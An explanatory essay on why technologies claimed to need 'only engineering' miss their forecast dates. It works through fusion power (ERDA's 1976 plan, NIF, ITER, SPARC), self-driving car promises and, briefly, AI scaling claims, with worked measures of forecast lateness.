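# Why technologies said to need only engineering miss their forecast dates, and whether AI forecasts share the pattern

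## What "only engineering remains" means, and how lateness is measured

Developers of a new technology often forecast when it will arrive, and often support the date by claiming that the science is done and only engineering remains. They have said this of fusion power (electricity from joining light atomic nuclei), self-driving cars and quantum computers. Many of their dates passed without the technology, though some forecasts of the same kind came true. Before asking why, it helps to define the claim and decide how to measure lateness.

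A recent example is IBM's (2025) announcement in June 2025 that it would deliver Starling, which it described as the first large-scale, fault-tolerant quantum computer, by 2029. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which pick up errors far more often than the bits of an ordinary computer, and a fault-tolerant one corrects those errors as it runs. "The science has been solved," said Jay Gambetta, IBM's vice president of quantum operations, in Live Science's *IBM will build monster 10,000-qubit quantum computer by 2029*. Gambetta added that scaling up was now just an engineering challenge. IBM wants Starling to run 100 million operations in a calculation, while the machines of the time could run about 5,000.

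### Three meanings of "the theory is settled"

Settled theory is the claim that building a technology requires no new scientific knowledge. Someone who makes it may mean any of three things:

1. Known physical laws permit the device.
2. A tested model predicts how the planned design will perform.
3. A smaller version already works.

These give very different support to a date, and knowing that physics permits a technology gives almost none. By 1903 the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had shown from basic principles that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit. According to Fourmilab, he had no idea how to build the engines, the tanks or the guidance system, and the first satellite flew 54 years later.

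Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of building products atom by atom, calls this kind of study "exploratory engineering" and describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". Such an analysis doesn't yield a year. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but objects that it gives little indication of how fast the capacity will come. He guessed that it would take one to three centuries.

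In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, published on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones finds no obvious breach of physical law in Drexler's designs. But he holds that the science needed to build them is "very far from being understood", partly because surface forces and random thermal motion matter so much at the nanoscale. Some proponents had called a working fabricator plausible within a decade, which Jones considers highly implausible even if all the science were under control.

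Known physical laws can permit a device even when nobody has a model good enough to design it. The clearest case is the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in Livermore, California. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off x-rays that crush a capsule of fusion fuel. The goal was ignition, the point at which the fuel releases more energy than it took to start the reaction. A two-year campaign to achieve ignition ended in September 2012 without succeeding.

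The engineering was largely finished, and the remaining problem was scientific. The laser exceeded its design energy and power, and the targets were better than expected. Computer simulations had predicted that the designs would ignite or come close, but the capsules reached about a tenth of the required value on the campaign's own performance index. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012), which summarised outside reviewers' opinions for the US Energy Department, called the gap between simulation and experiment the most important issue to address. One official said in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) that if the codes had been accurate, he would have been announcing ignition.

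Ignition was physically possible all along. A capsule fired in August 2021 was the first to ignite at the facility, with a yield of 1.39 megajoules, according to *Influence of mass ablation on ignition and burn propagation* (2022). *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (Swadling, Farmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the facility now reaches ignition routinely, but fusion output still peaks 400 to 700 trillionths of a second later than simulations predict. To get the timing right, modellers have to lower the simulated laser power by as much as 15–20%. With such corrections the simulations can guide small changes to a design, but not large ones, so the laboratory has to rely on repeated trials, which add cost and time. Without a predictive model, a forecaster cannot know how many trials are left.

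A working small version is better evidence than a calculation, but engineers still have to extrapolate from it to full size. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* recounts that NIF's designers had models, built on many years of lower-energy experiments, that predicted ignition at 1.8 megajoules. The extrapolation failed. IBM's small quantum computers run today, but errors accumulate as engineers add qubits, so the main obstacle grows with size.

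The word "only" can also understate the work left. Konvoy, an investor's newsletter, lists materials that survive neutrons, "fuel that does not exist yet", and a way to handle the heat among the things fusion still lacks, and classes them all as engineering. But finding a material that nobody has made yet looks much like research. Engineering problems can also be enough to stop a technology by themselves. Parkins, Krumhansl and Starr made this claim about fusion in the title of their 1997 piece, *Insurmountable Engineering Problems Seen as Ruling out 'Fusion Power to the People'*.

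### Four milestones

A date also has to be a date for something. The International Energy Agency (IEA) grades technologies on an eleven-step readiness scale, which IEA Fuel Cell's *What is the TRL?* lists in full, from "initial idea" to "proof of stability". For judging forecasts, four coarser milestones are enough:

- Proof of principle: the central effect works in a test, at whatever cost.
- Full demonstration: a complete system does the whole job at full scale.
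- First commercial use: a paying customer relies on it.
- Wide use: it holds a substantial share of its market.

Even successful technologies can take decades to reach the market or come into wide use. Solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and LEDs took 10 to 30 years to get from first prototype to commercial sale, according to the IEA's *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario*. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) traced 13 technologies from invention to wide use and found that this took from 20 to almost 70 years. They had to define wide use themselves because the literature had no agreed definition.

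A technology can also reach the market and see little adoption. The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports that, of the 640 energy technologies the agency tracks, about 115 are commercially available but hardly anyone has adopted them. Almost 80 of those had been available for more than five years. Around 40% of the technologies that had not yet reached the market in 2020 have since moved up at least one step, compared with only 20% of those already on sale.

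Readers can therefore easily mistake a forecast of one milestone for a forecast of another. In December 2022 a NIF shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. US officials presented this proof of principle as a step toward commercial fusion within a decade. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) objected that the energy secretary had left out the energy needed to make the laser beams. With that energy included, the output was about 1% of the input.

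Critics make the same mistake in reverse when they say that US planners promised fusion electricity on the market by 1998. The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) had only a demonstration reactor running in that year in its reference case, and left commercialisation to an industry that would develop alongside the programme.

"Ignition" can refer to two different events. The August 2021 shot counts as ignition because the fuel's own heating took over, but it released less energy than the laser had delivered. The December 2022 shot was the first to release more. Measured from the end of the 2012 campaign, ignition came almost nine years late if defined by self-heating and a little over ten if defined by energy released.

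### Horizon, error and conditions

The horizon of a forecast is the number of years between when it was made and the forecast date. Its signed error is the actual date minus the forecast date, so the error is positive if the technology came late and negative if it came early. Dividing the error by the horizon makes short and long forecasts comparable, because being three years late is a much worse miss on a two-year forecast than on a thirty-year one.

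ERDA's reference case works out as follows. The demonstration reactor does not exist in 2026, so the error is still growing:

horizon = 1998 − 1976 = 22 years

signed error ≥ 2026 − 1998 = 28 years

error ÷ horizon ≥ 28 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.27, or 127%

Put another way, the planners allowed 22 years for a job that has already taken 50.

That figure is unfair to them if the money never came. The 1998 date assumed one of five funding levels, and ERDA warned that at the lowest level a practical fusion system might never appear. A conditional forecast gives a date that holds only if a stated condition is met. If the condition fails, the outcome doesn't test the forecast, which should be scored "untested" rather than "wrong". The 28 years still measure how far off a reader would have been by taking 1998 as a plain prediction. That reader also needed a forecast of what Congress would pay.

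Conditions can also give forecasters an excuse for missing their dates. ERDA's planners made their dates depend on physics results as well as funding, so full budgets would not have guaranteed the 1998 date. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion centre, likewise writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that the timeline depends on "sustained investment and technical progress". Anyone can check investment against a budget, but lateness is mostly slow technical progress, so a forecast that is conditional on that progress can never fail.

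Some of a forecast's conditions become known only after its date is missed. After the NIF campaign ended, an official told Physics Today that the campaign's schedule had assumed the simulation codes were a good guide. That assumption was part of the forecast, so its failure does not excuse the missed date. A review panel had already complained that deadlines for experimental discovery are "often unrealistic", according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone*.

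### Two traps in reading the record

If a technology has not arrived yet, its delay so far is only a lower bound on its final delay. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the US agency responsible for NIF reported in May 2016 that the question was "if" the facility would reach ignition in its current configuration and "not when". Ignition was then at least three and a half years late, and the final delay was two to three times that. Leaving out unfinished cases makes forecasters look more accurate than they are, because the longest delays are the most likely to be still running. Counting the delay so far as final has the same effect, but weaker.

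Lower bounds on lateness also make recent forecasts look more accurate than they are. In *Fusion power's future*, a letter, Turchi (2022), a physicist with 60 years in the field, recalls that when fusion research was 10 years old the reactor was 10 years away, at 20 it was 20 years away, and so on. Suppose the research is now 70 years old. The forecast made at age 10 named year 20, so it is at least 50 years late, or 500% of its horizon. The forecast made at age 30 named year 60, so it is at least 10 years late, or 33%. The forecast made at age 40 isn't due for another decade. Measured lateness falls across this sequence because less time has passed since the later dates, not because forecasting improved.

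The other trap is selective memory, because people retell the famous misses and forget the forecasts that were met and the technologies that came late but became ordinary. Turchi remembers the same thirty-year joke being told about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. People no longer tell that joke, so the usual list of late technologies omits the case. Selection can also hide failures. All 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied had succeeded, so their range of 20 to 70 years excludes everything that never reached the market. Fixing the list of forecasts before looking up their outcomes guards against these biases.

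### The AI version of the claim

In AI, the corresponding claim is that known methods and more computation will suffice. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that he was confident the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work (Fortune, 2025). Lockwood, in *The Intelligence Age*, quotes an earlier essay in which Altman wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, "got predictably better with scale". That remark is based on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computation. The claim therefore rests on smaller versions that already work and on formulas that predict at least one measure of performance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that mathematically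 sound ideas now tend to work, and that they differ in how much engineering and computation they take.

Some people in the field disagree that ideas are the easy part. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI systems to take over so much of the engineering that good ideas become the scarcer input. Altman has since bet that researchers will find another new architecture, with a gain as large as that from the architecture behind today's language models. Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, argues in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that this is an admission that AGI depends on such a find. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman expects such an architecture to exist and does not say that AGI requires it.

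## Fusion power: seventy years of dates

In February 1968 the magazine *Science News* reported a forecast by David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Rose thought fusion research was going so well that full-scale development could begin within five years, and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, somewhere between 1993 and 2003. No fusion plant supplies a grid 23 years after the later date, so the forecast has overrun its 35-year horizon by about two-thirds. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprinted the forecast half a century later beside newer dates, including a 2025 start for the ITER reactor in France, which has since been missed too.

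Rose's optimism had some basis. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) reports that physicists sketched most of the basic approaches to fusion in the 1950s, using well-known electromagnetic theory and nuclear physics. The theory was settled in the weakest sense, that known laws permit a fusion reactor. The fuel has to become a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons separate from its nuclei, and magnetic fields have to keep it off the walls. Plasma proved much harder to hold than the first researchers had hoped. In the late 1960s, Soviet physicists announced far better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, and laboratories elsewhere rushed to build their own.

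### The 1976 plan and the money that never came

ERDA's planners offered five dates in 1976, one for each level of funding. The 1998 demonstration reactor was the middle case.

| Funding level | ERDA's name for it | Demonstration reactor running |
|---|---|---|
| I | Level of effort research | Possibly never |
| II | Moderately expanding, sequential | Early 21st century |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 |
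| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 |

The estimated total cost, from 1978 to the planned start of the first demonstration reactor, was roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars. In the middle case, the money would pay for a series of tokamaks: the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, a machine to test ignition, an experimental power reactor and finally the demonstration reactor.

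Each of these dates assumed a level of risk as well as a budget, and nobody had quantified that level. ERDA noted that a programme could aim for the same year on a smaller budget if it took more risk by starting each machine with fewer results from the one before. Its planners couldn't work out whether the faster programmes were riskier overall, because a larger budget also pays for overlapping experiments.

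Congress wrote the goal into law with the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed in October 1980. The Act called for what Dean describes as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort to build a demonstration plant around the end of the century. Three months later President Reagan took office and declared the energy crisis over. The government never carried out the Act's provisions and built only one machine in the planned series, TFTR.

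A second official date was also abandoned. In 1990 a panel advising the energy secretary recommended 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant. The panel assumed that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996, and that the government would build a compact tokamak to test ignition. Congress provided $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997, and the compact tokamak never got past the design stage. Congress also had TFTR shut down, withdrew the United States from the ITER collaboration and told the Energy Department to stop running its fusion programme to a schedule. The department's advisers then drew up a programme with no date for a demonstration plant.

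Both forecasts were conditional, and in both cases the condition failed, so they belong under "untested".

### How far the funding defence goes

Many fusion researchers blame fusion's delay on a lack of money. Dean argued this bluntly in *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002), writing that fusion had been certified "ready for engineering development for more than 20 years" but that a "weak-willed government" would not manage and fund it. Dean had chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, and so was well informed but had a stake in the question.

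The shortfall was large. The planned $15 billion averages a little over $700 million a year over the fiscal years 1978 to 1998. Consumer prices rose about two and a half times between 1978 and 1997, so the 1997 budget of $225 million was worth around $90 million in 1978 dollars, or an eighth of the planned average. That was close to the low point, and budgets in the early 1980s were higher. The end of the energy crisis, a cause outside the laboratories, also contributed to the first big cuts.

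The machines that governments did pay for made real progress, which also supports the defence. By the mid-1990s TFTR and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England had each produced over 10 megawatts of fusion power for short periods. Dean describes their plasma conditions as approximating break-even, which is generous, since JET's best shot of the decade, in 1997, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Still, a 1976 planner would have considered the first step of the chain more or less complete.

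Lack of money explains less about the forecasts on either side of this period. Rose expected full-scale development by 1973. Dean calls the 1970s fusion's "Golden Age" of large budget increases, yet in 1976 ERDA still listed establishing technical feasibility among its short-term objectives. The biggest increases followed the 1973 oil crisis, so they came late for Rose's date. The two largest fusion projects since then, the National Ignition Facility and ITER, were funded and still ran late.

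The defence also treats the price as a given. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the United States left ITER in 1998 because of its €10 billion price. Designers then halved the cost, but by 2010 the estimate had climbed to about €15 billion. ITER is expensive mainly because it is enormous, and it has to be that large because plasma loses heat much faster than physicists first expected. Some of the funding problem therefore came from the physics.

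### Why the machines have to be so large

A fusion plasma has to be dense enough, and hold its heat long enough, for fusion to make up for the heat that leaks out. How well it holds heat is usually measured by the energy confinement time, which is the energy stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which it escapes. ERDA's planners chose a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, as the fuel because the product of density and confinement time it needs is at most a tenth of that for any other fuel under consideration. They still had to know what confinement time a given machine would reach.

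Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines and, in the simplest picture, move outward only when they collide. Physicists could calculate the losses from collisions, and if those were the only losses, quite small reactors would work. Real tokamaks lose heat many times faster because the steep temperature drop between the core and the edge drives turbulence, small eddies that carry heat outward. ITER's designers could not calculate turbulence reliably enough to use it to decide how big the machine should be.

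They used a statistical fit instead. Researchers pooled measurements from tokamaks around the world and fitted a power law to them. The version behind ITER's design has the name IPB98(y,2), after the project's 1998 "physics basis":

τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × P^−0.69 × n^0.41 × M^0.19 × R^1.97 × ε^0.58 × κ^0.78

Here τ is the confinement time in seconds, I is the plasma current in millions of amperes, B is the magnetic field in tesla, P is the heat flowing out in megawatts, and n is the density in units of 10^19 particles per cubic metre. M is the average mass of the fuel nuclei in atomic mass units. R is the radius of the plasma ring in metres, ε is the ratio of the plasma tube's radius to the ring's, and κ is how far the tube's cross-section is stretched vertically.

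Two exponents explain most of ITER's size. The exponent on P is negative, so heating the plasma harder makes it lose energy faster. Doubling the power cuts the confinement time by 38%, so the stored energy rises by only 24%. The exponent on R is close to 2, so doubling the radius with everything else fixed nearly quadruples the confinement time. The formula gives a confinement time of about 3.6 seconds for ITER's design values, which include a current of 15 million amperes, a field of 5.3 tesla and a radius of 6.2 metres.

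The formula fits the data fairly well, with a typical error of around 15%, but ITER lies well outside the data's range. Its tokamak has nearly ten times the volume of the largest existing one, according to the ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024). Applying the formula to ITER means assuming that the same exponents hold at that size and that the plasma stays in H-mode, the well-insulated state of the plasmas in the data. Larger tokamaks also tended to run larger currents, so the fit can't fully separate the effects of size and current.

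ITER's plasma is also meant to get most of its heat from its own fusion reactions, whereas the tokamaks in the data got nearly all of theirs from outside. The goal is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of outside heating. A fifth of the fusion power comes out as charged particles that stay in the plasma, and they would supply 100 megawatts of heat, twice as much as the outside heating. ITER is intended partly to test whether a plasma that mostly heats itself loses heat at the same rate as one heated from outside.

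The 1976 planners knew the underlying physical laws and had several small working machines, but they had no tested model of a full-size one. They acknowledged this by making their dates depend on physics results. The stronger claim that fusion needed only engineering came later.

### The National Ignition Facility: wrong in both directions

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a good test of the funding defence because the government funded it. The laser cost $3.5 billion, and in 2011 and 2012 the ignition campaign received $109 million a year on top of the facility's running costs.

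When NIF began operating in 2009, its proponents gave "virtual assurances" of ignition, according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016). *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012* describes a softer formal aim, which was to assemble everything a precision campaign needed and, "if possible", to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. It also says that nobody fully understood all the physics of ignition. But the review was published in 2014, after the campaign had missed that date, so the "if possible" may partly reflect hindsight.

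NIF opened with almost none of the instruments that ignition experiments required, and installing and testing them took about half of the three years. The rest of the time was lost because the simulation codes had got some of the physics wrong. Crandall's July 2012 summary of the outside reviews gives the details.

The capsule's shell had to move inward at about 370 kilometres per second to ignite the fuel. Above about 300 kilometres per second, shell material began mixing into the fuel and the output fell sharply. The designers had expected to burn the shell down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing became a problem, but it became one with 0.40 milligrams still left. Pressure at the centre reached only a third to a half of what ignition required. The simulations also gave inaccurate values for the x-rays driving the capsule, and modellers had to apply a correction of up to 60% to match the measurements.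 Better data on the shell material reduced the correction to about 20% shortly before the review.

None of the reviewers thought ignition was likely by the end of 2012. Several were optimistic that it would come "within a few years", and some wondered whether the laser had enough energy to achieve it at all.

After the deadline passed, the goal became less clear. Donald Cook, the responsible official, told Physics Today in 2012 that "ignition was never the endgame" and that NIF's real purpose was to look after the nuclear weapons stockpile. NIF did have that purpose from the start, but the National Ignition Facility was also named for ignition. By 2016 the agency had set itself a new task, to determine by 2020 whether NIF could ignite. In a report that May, it found "no known configuration, specific target design, or approach" that would guarantee success, and blamed the earlier failure on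 simulations that left out necessary physics and on poor management of the science.

Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, took the report as vindication. In 1995 he had predicted that instabilities in the plasma and unpredictable magnetic fields would prevent the even compression that ignition needs. He told Physics Today that it had taken the field 21 years and "many billions of dollars" to prove him right.

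Five years later a capsule did ignite, and the net-energy shot followed in December 2022. That shot used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, and the laser had already reached 1.86 megajoules before the May 2012 review, so a large increase in energy does not explain the success.

By the December 2022 definition, the 2009 promise looked a little over three years ahead and was off by ten. The later pessimism also did badly, though to varying degrees. The agency had only expressed doubt, which isn't always a mistake even if the doubted event happens, but Bodner had made an actual prediction. Uneven compression was a real obstacle, as the 2012 reviewers also found, but it did not prevent ignition. Nobody had a model that could predict either success or failure, so the codes' poor record was weaker evidence for "never" than it looked in 2016.

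### ITER: a start date that keeps moving away

ITER goes back to a 1985 summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Seven partners are building it: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, which rejoined in 2003. Physics World's timeline gives most of its successive dates for starting up:

| Year of schedule | Planned start | Years to go |
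|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| 2012 | 2020 | 8 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

The date before all of these was 2016. Between 2011 and 2024 thirteen years went by and the start moved back fifteen, so ITER was further from starting at the end than at the beginning. (The rule of thumb that a late project will need as long again as it has already taken would have done better than any of the official schedules.)

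The last step in the table overstates the delay because the milestone also changed. The "first plasma" planned for 2025 was a brief test at 100,000 amperes in an unfinished machine, to be followed by years of further assembly. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, has called that test "rather symbolic". Under the new plan, research begins in 2034 with a much more complete machine. Milestones that mean the same thing in both plans slipped less. Full magnetic energy moved by about three years, from 2033 to 2036, and the use of deuterium–tritium fuel moved by four, from 2035 to 2039. A headline of "nine years late" and a project statement of "four years late" can both be accurate because they refer to different milestones.

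The ITER Organization blames the delay on the pandemic, first-of-a-kind components that were harder to make than expected, quality problems that required repairs, and planning that was "too optimistic" about some manufacturing and assembly. Physics World adds cracks in cooling pipes and a halt that the French nuclear regulator ordered in early 2022 over radiation shielding. The delay will cost another €5 billion.

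None of these causes involves turbulence, because ITER has not yet held a plasma. The delays so far come almost entirely from engineering and management, which were supposed to be predictable. Under the current plan, the main test of the extrapolated confinement law begins in 2039. If ITER's plasma loses heat faster than the law predicts, the project will be delayed further.

Assembly has gone better lately. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine sections had been installed almost six months ahead of schedule. According to Luo's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* (2026), the seventh followed in November, and the last two should be in place by the second quarter of 2027. This is a good sign for the 2034 date, though workers still have to weld the ring shut and commission everything inside it.

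### SPARC and the private companies' dates

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of MIT, is trying to build a smaller machine than ITER by using stronger magnets. For a plasma of fixed size and shape, the current it can safely carry rises in proportion to the magnetic field. The confinement formula raises current to the power 0.93 and field to the power 0.15, so confinement time rises roughly in proportion to the field (to the power 1.08). A stronger field can therefore make up for a smaller plasma. The company's demonstration tokamak, SPARC, is designed to reach 12.2 tesla with magnets made from a newer superconducting tape. The original design called for a fifth of ITER's fusion power in about 1/65 of its volume.

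MIT News' 2018 launch announcement, *MIT and newly formed company launch novel approach to fusion power*, is a clear example of a settled-theory claim. It said SPARC would rely on "conservative physics", with the greatest uncertainty in the magnets, which would take three years. Once they worked, designing SPARC would be a "relatively straightforward evolution" from existing tokamaks, and power plants could follow within 15 years of the launch, by 2033. The announcement set no year for SPARC, but the same page quotes a TechCrunch report that the company expected to build its smallest possible reactor by 2025.

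The magnets arrived about on time, and a large prototype worked in 2021. The straightforward part ran late. Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an August post on the company's own blog, that SPARC would start up "in coming months". It will run simple test plasmas first and try later to produce more fusion energy than the plasma needs for heating. In August 2026 SPARC was eight months past its forecast date of the end of 2025, a delay that is small by fusion's standards but still growing.

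SPARC does have a margin for error that NIF lacked in 2009. The company says it designed the machine to produce ten times more fusion power than heating power, so it could fall well short of its models and still break even. This margin is a sensible way to deal with an uncertain scaling law, and it makes the break-even milestone more believable than the 2033 power plant. Staedter's *Fifteen years to a fusion power plant might be a reach* quotes an ITER scientist who called the 15-year date "very ambitious, if not overly ambitious". A power plant needs many things that SPARC will never test, including a way to turn the heat into electricity.

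Money is also less scarce than it was in the 1990s, at least for the leading companies. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the new funding follows $863 million raised the year before. If SPARC now misses its dates, it will be hard to blame a lack of money. The other prominent private date is for Helion, which plans to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028, according to *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (TechSpot, 2026). *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, September 2026) reported that the company had begun to hedge on its timeline. Companies that depend on investment have obvious reasons to announce early dates.

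### Is fusion still "always 30 years away"?

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) tries to measure how fusion forecasts have changed, using remarks from 45 publications between 1986 and 2022. It records how many years away each remark put fusion and fits separate trends for a first demonstration plant and for commercial plants. It concludes that the old joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking" and that progress is accelerating.

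The data are too weak to support that conclusion. About a dozen of the entries only quote the joke. The study counts as 50-year forecasts both a 2009 paper that repeats "as the old joke goes" and a 2011 book that set out "to dispel the notion" that fusion is always 50 years away. Nearly all of these entries are in the commercial series, where they make up around two-fifths of the data. The study's justification is that people who quote a number probably share its sentiment, but the 2011 book, at least, quoted the number to dispute it.

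Other entries have different problems. One, dated 2005, has a demonstration plant 20 years away, in 2025. Its source is Dean's history of the US programme, which was reporting the 1990 panel's target. That was a 35-year forecast, conditional on budgets that never came, and the study logs it as a fresh 20-year one. Two more entries are the same sentence, "within 30 years", from the 2005 and 2012 editions of one book. (As evidence for the joke, that pair is hard to beat.)

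The straight-line trends are not statistically significant (p = 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial ones). If nothing had changed, scatter alone would produce slopes at least this large about one time in five or six. The paper's text also swaps the two slopes at one point, giving demonstration plants the −0.43 that the results table lists for commercial plants, though its next sentence gives them correctly. The curved fits are significant (p = 0.017 and 0.004) and show expectations worsening until the 2000s and improving afterwards, but they use the same entries.

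Even if the slopes were reliable, they would be discouraging. When a forecast is on track, the estimated time remaining falls by one year every year, a slope of −1. At a slope of −0.25, the estimated time to a demonstration plant falls by only two and a half years per decade, so its expected date moves seven and a half years later.

Takeda and colleagues also summarize how far away forecasters thought fusion was at different times. Forecasts put it 19.3 years away 30 years before the paper was written, 28.3 years away 20 years before, 27.8 years away 10 years before, and 17.8 years away at the time of writing. Counting from 2023, those forecasts point to about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The first date has already passed without fusion power. The expected date did not move between 2013 and 2023, which may reflect real progress or may only reflect the many start-up companies among the recent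 entries. In either case, the agreement between the last two forecasts doesn't show that 2041 is accurate.

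## Self-driving cars: from a flawless demonstration to a working service

Unlike fusion researchers, who have never had a power plant, developers of self-driving cars early on had vehicles that drove themselves, and they based their forecast dates on them. In June 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem" and said complete autonomy was less than two years away. This was settled theory in the third sense, that a smaller version already works. The early cars were a smaller version in that they could handle only a limited range of situations.

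### What four companies promised

The table gives one promise about first commercial use from each of four companies. Where a company named only a year, the error is measured from the end of that year, which favours the forecaster.

| Promise | Date named | What happened | Signed error | Error ÷ horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012: ordinary people will be able to ride within five years | September 2017 | Driverless rides opened to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 | +3 years | 60% |
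| Ford, August 2016: a ride service using cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford gave up the project in 2022 | at least +4.9 years | at least 90% |
| General Motors, November 2017: driverless taxis in large cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began paid driverless rides in part of San Francisco in June 2022 | +2.5 years | 120% |
| Tesla, April 2019: robotaxis with nobody supervising | 2020 | A few cars in Austin, Texas, began running without a supervisor in January 2026 | +5 years | 300% |

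The size of these errors depends heavily on what counts as keeping the promise. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, began driving selected Phoenix families in April 2017 with an employee behind the wheel. If those rides count, Google was on time. GM had talked of launching at scale, which Cruise never did. Musk also forecast in 2019 that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but in early December 2026 Tesla had fewer than 2,000 registered in Texas, its main market.

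Every year from 2019 to 2023, Musk said that some version of Tesla's full self-driving would arrive that same year. The forecast date kept moving back, as it did for fusion, but it was always less than a year away rather than 30. His narrower promises have since done better. In January 2025 he promised paid, unsupervised rides in Austin that June. The service opened on 22 June with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat, and the first cars without one followed seven months later. He also said that production of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, would start in April 2026, and it did, though slowly.

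The optimism went well beyond these companies. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) reprints a 2017 list of twenty predictions by executives. Eighteen had fallen due by the start of 2026, and Brooks counts none as met. His standard is strict, because he doesn't call a service driverless if its cars can ask remote staff for help, as Waymo's can. By that standard, the Google and GM promises in the table also remain unmet.

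Brooks also points out that the meaning of "self-driving car" has changed. It used to mean a car that a family would own and could send anywhere, but it now usually means a taxi that works inside a mapped area and has people on call. Scoring old forecasts against the new meaning makes them look less late than they were.

### Why a perfect ride said so little

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had a ride in one of Google's cars around 2014. A friend who worked on the project took him around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. Karpathy concluded that the technology was very close. He told the story in October 2025 to the podcaster Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, as an example of what he calls the demo-to-product gap. (Carnegie Mellon University, he noted, had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986.)

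Karpathy's explanation is a "march of nines". A system has its first nine when it works 90% of the time, its second at 99%, and its third at 99.9%. Each nine takes about the same amount of work, and a demonstration needs only the first. Karpathy thinks his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years, and says there are more to go.

He could have learned little about the car's reliability from his ride, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose he rode 30 miles without a mistake. That is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a car that makes one every ten miles. Patel puts human drivers at about one mistake in 400,000 miles. To match them, such a car would need more than four and a half tenfold improvements, or nines, and a passenger cannot tell how many of these the engineers have already made. At Karpathy's pace of roughly two years per nine, a car that still made a mistake every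 ten miles would have needed another eight to eleven years. That happens to fit the history fairly well, but he was guessing at the number of nines. Equal work per nine is also only one engineer's impression, though some mathematical models of reliability growth behave similarly.

This pattern arises because engineers fix the common problems first, since they meet them every day. The remaining failures come from situations that are each rare, so the cars have to drive much further to encounter the next batch. Brooks describes one such situation outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of a truck, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze by. A human driver would have understood at once that the truck was not going to move. Brooks walked toward the car three times to make it back up before it finally turned around, he presumes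 with help from a remote worker.

Some rare situations also get worse as the fleet grows. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop and, in some cases, to ask a remote worker for confirmation. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. A handful of test cars would never have exposed this problem. The company said it had set up the confirmation checks during early deployment and was now adapting them to its current size.

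Karpathy's other condition is that failures must have serious consequences, since a product whose failures are minor doesn't need 99.99% reliability. In driving, one failure can end a programme. In October 2023 a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise self-driving taxi, which hit her and dragged her along the road. Cruise was not fully open with regulators about what had happened. Brooks considers Cruise the early leader in the United States, but GM suspended the service within weeks of the accident and shut it down in December 2024.

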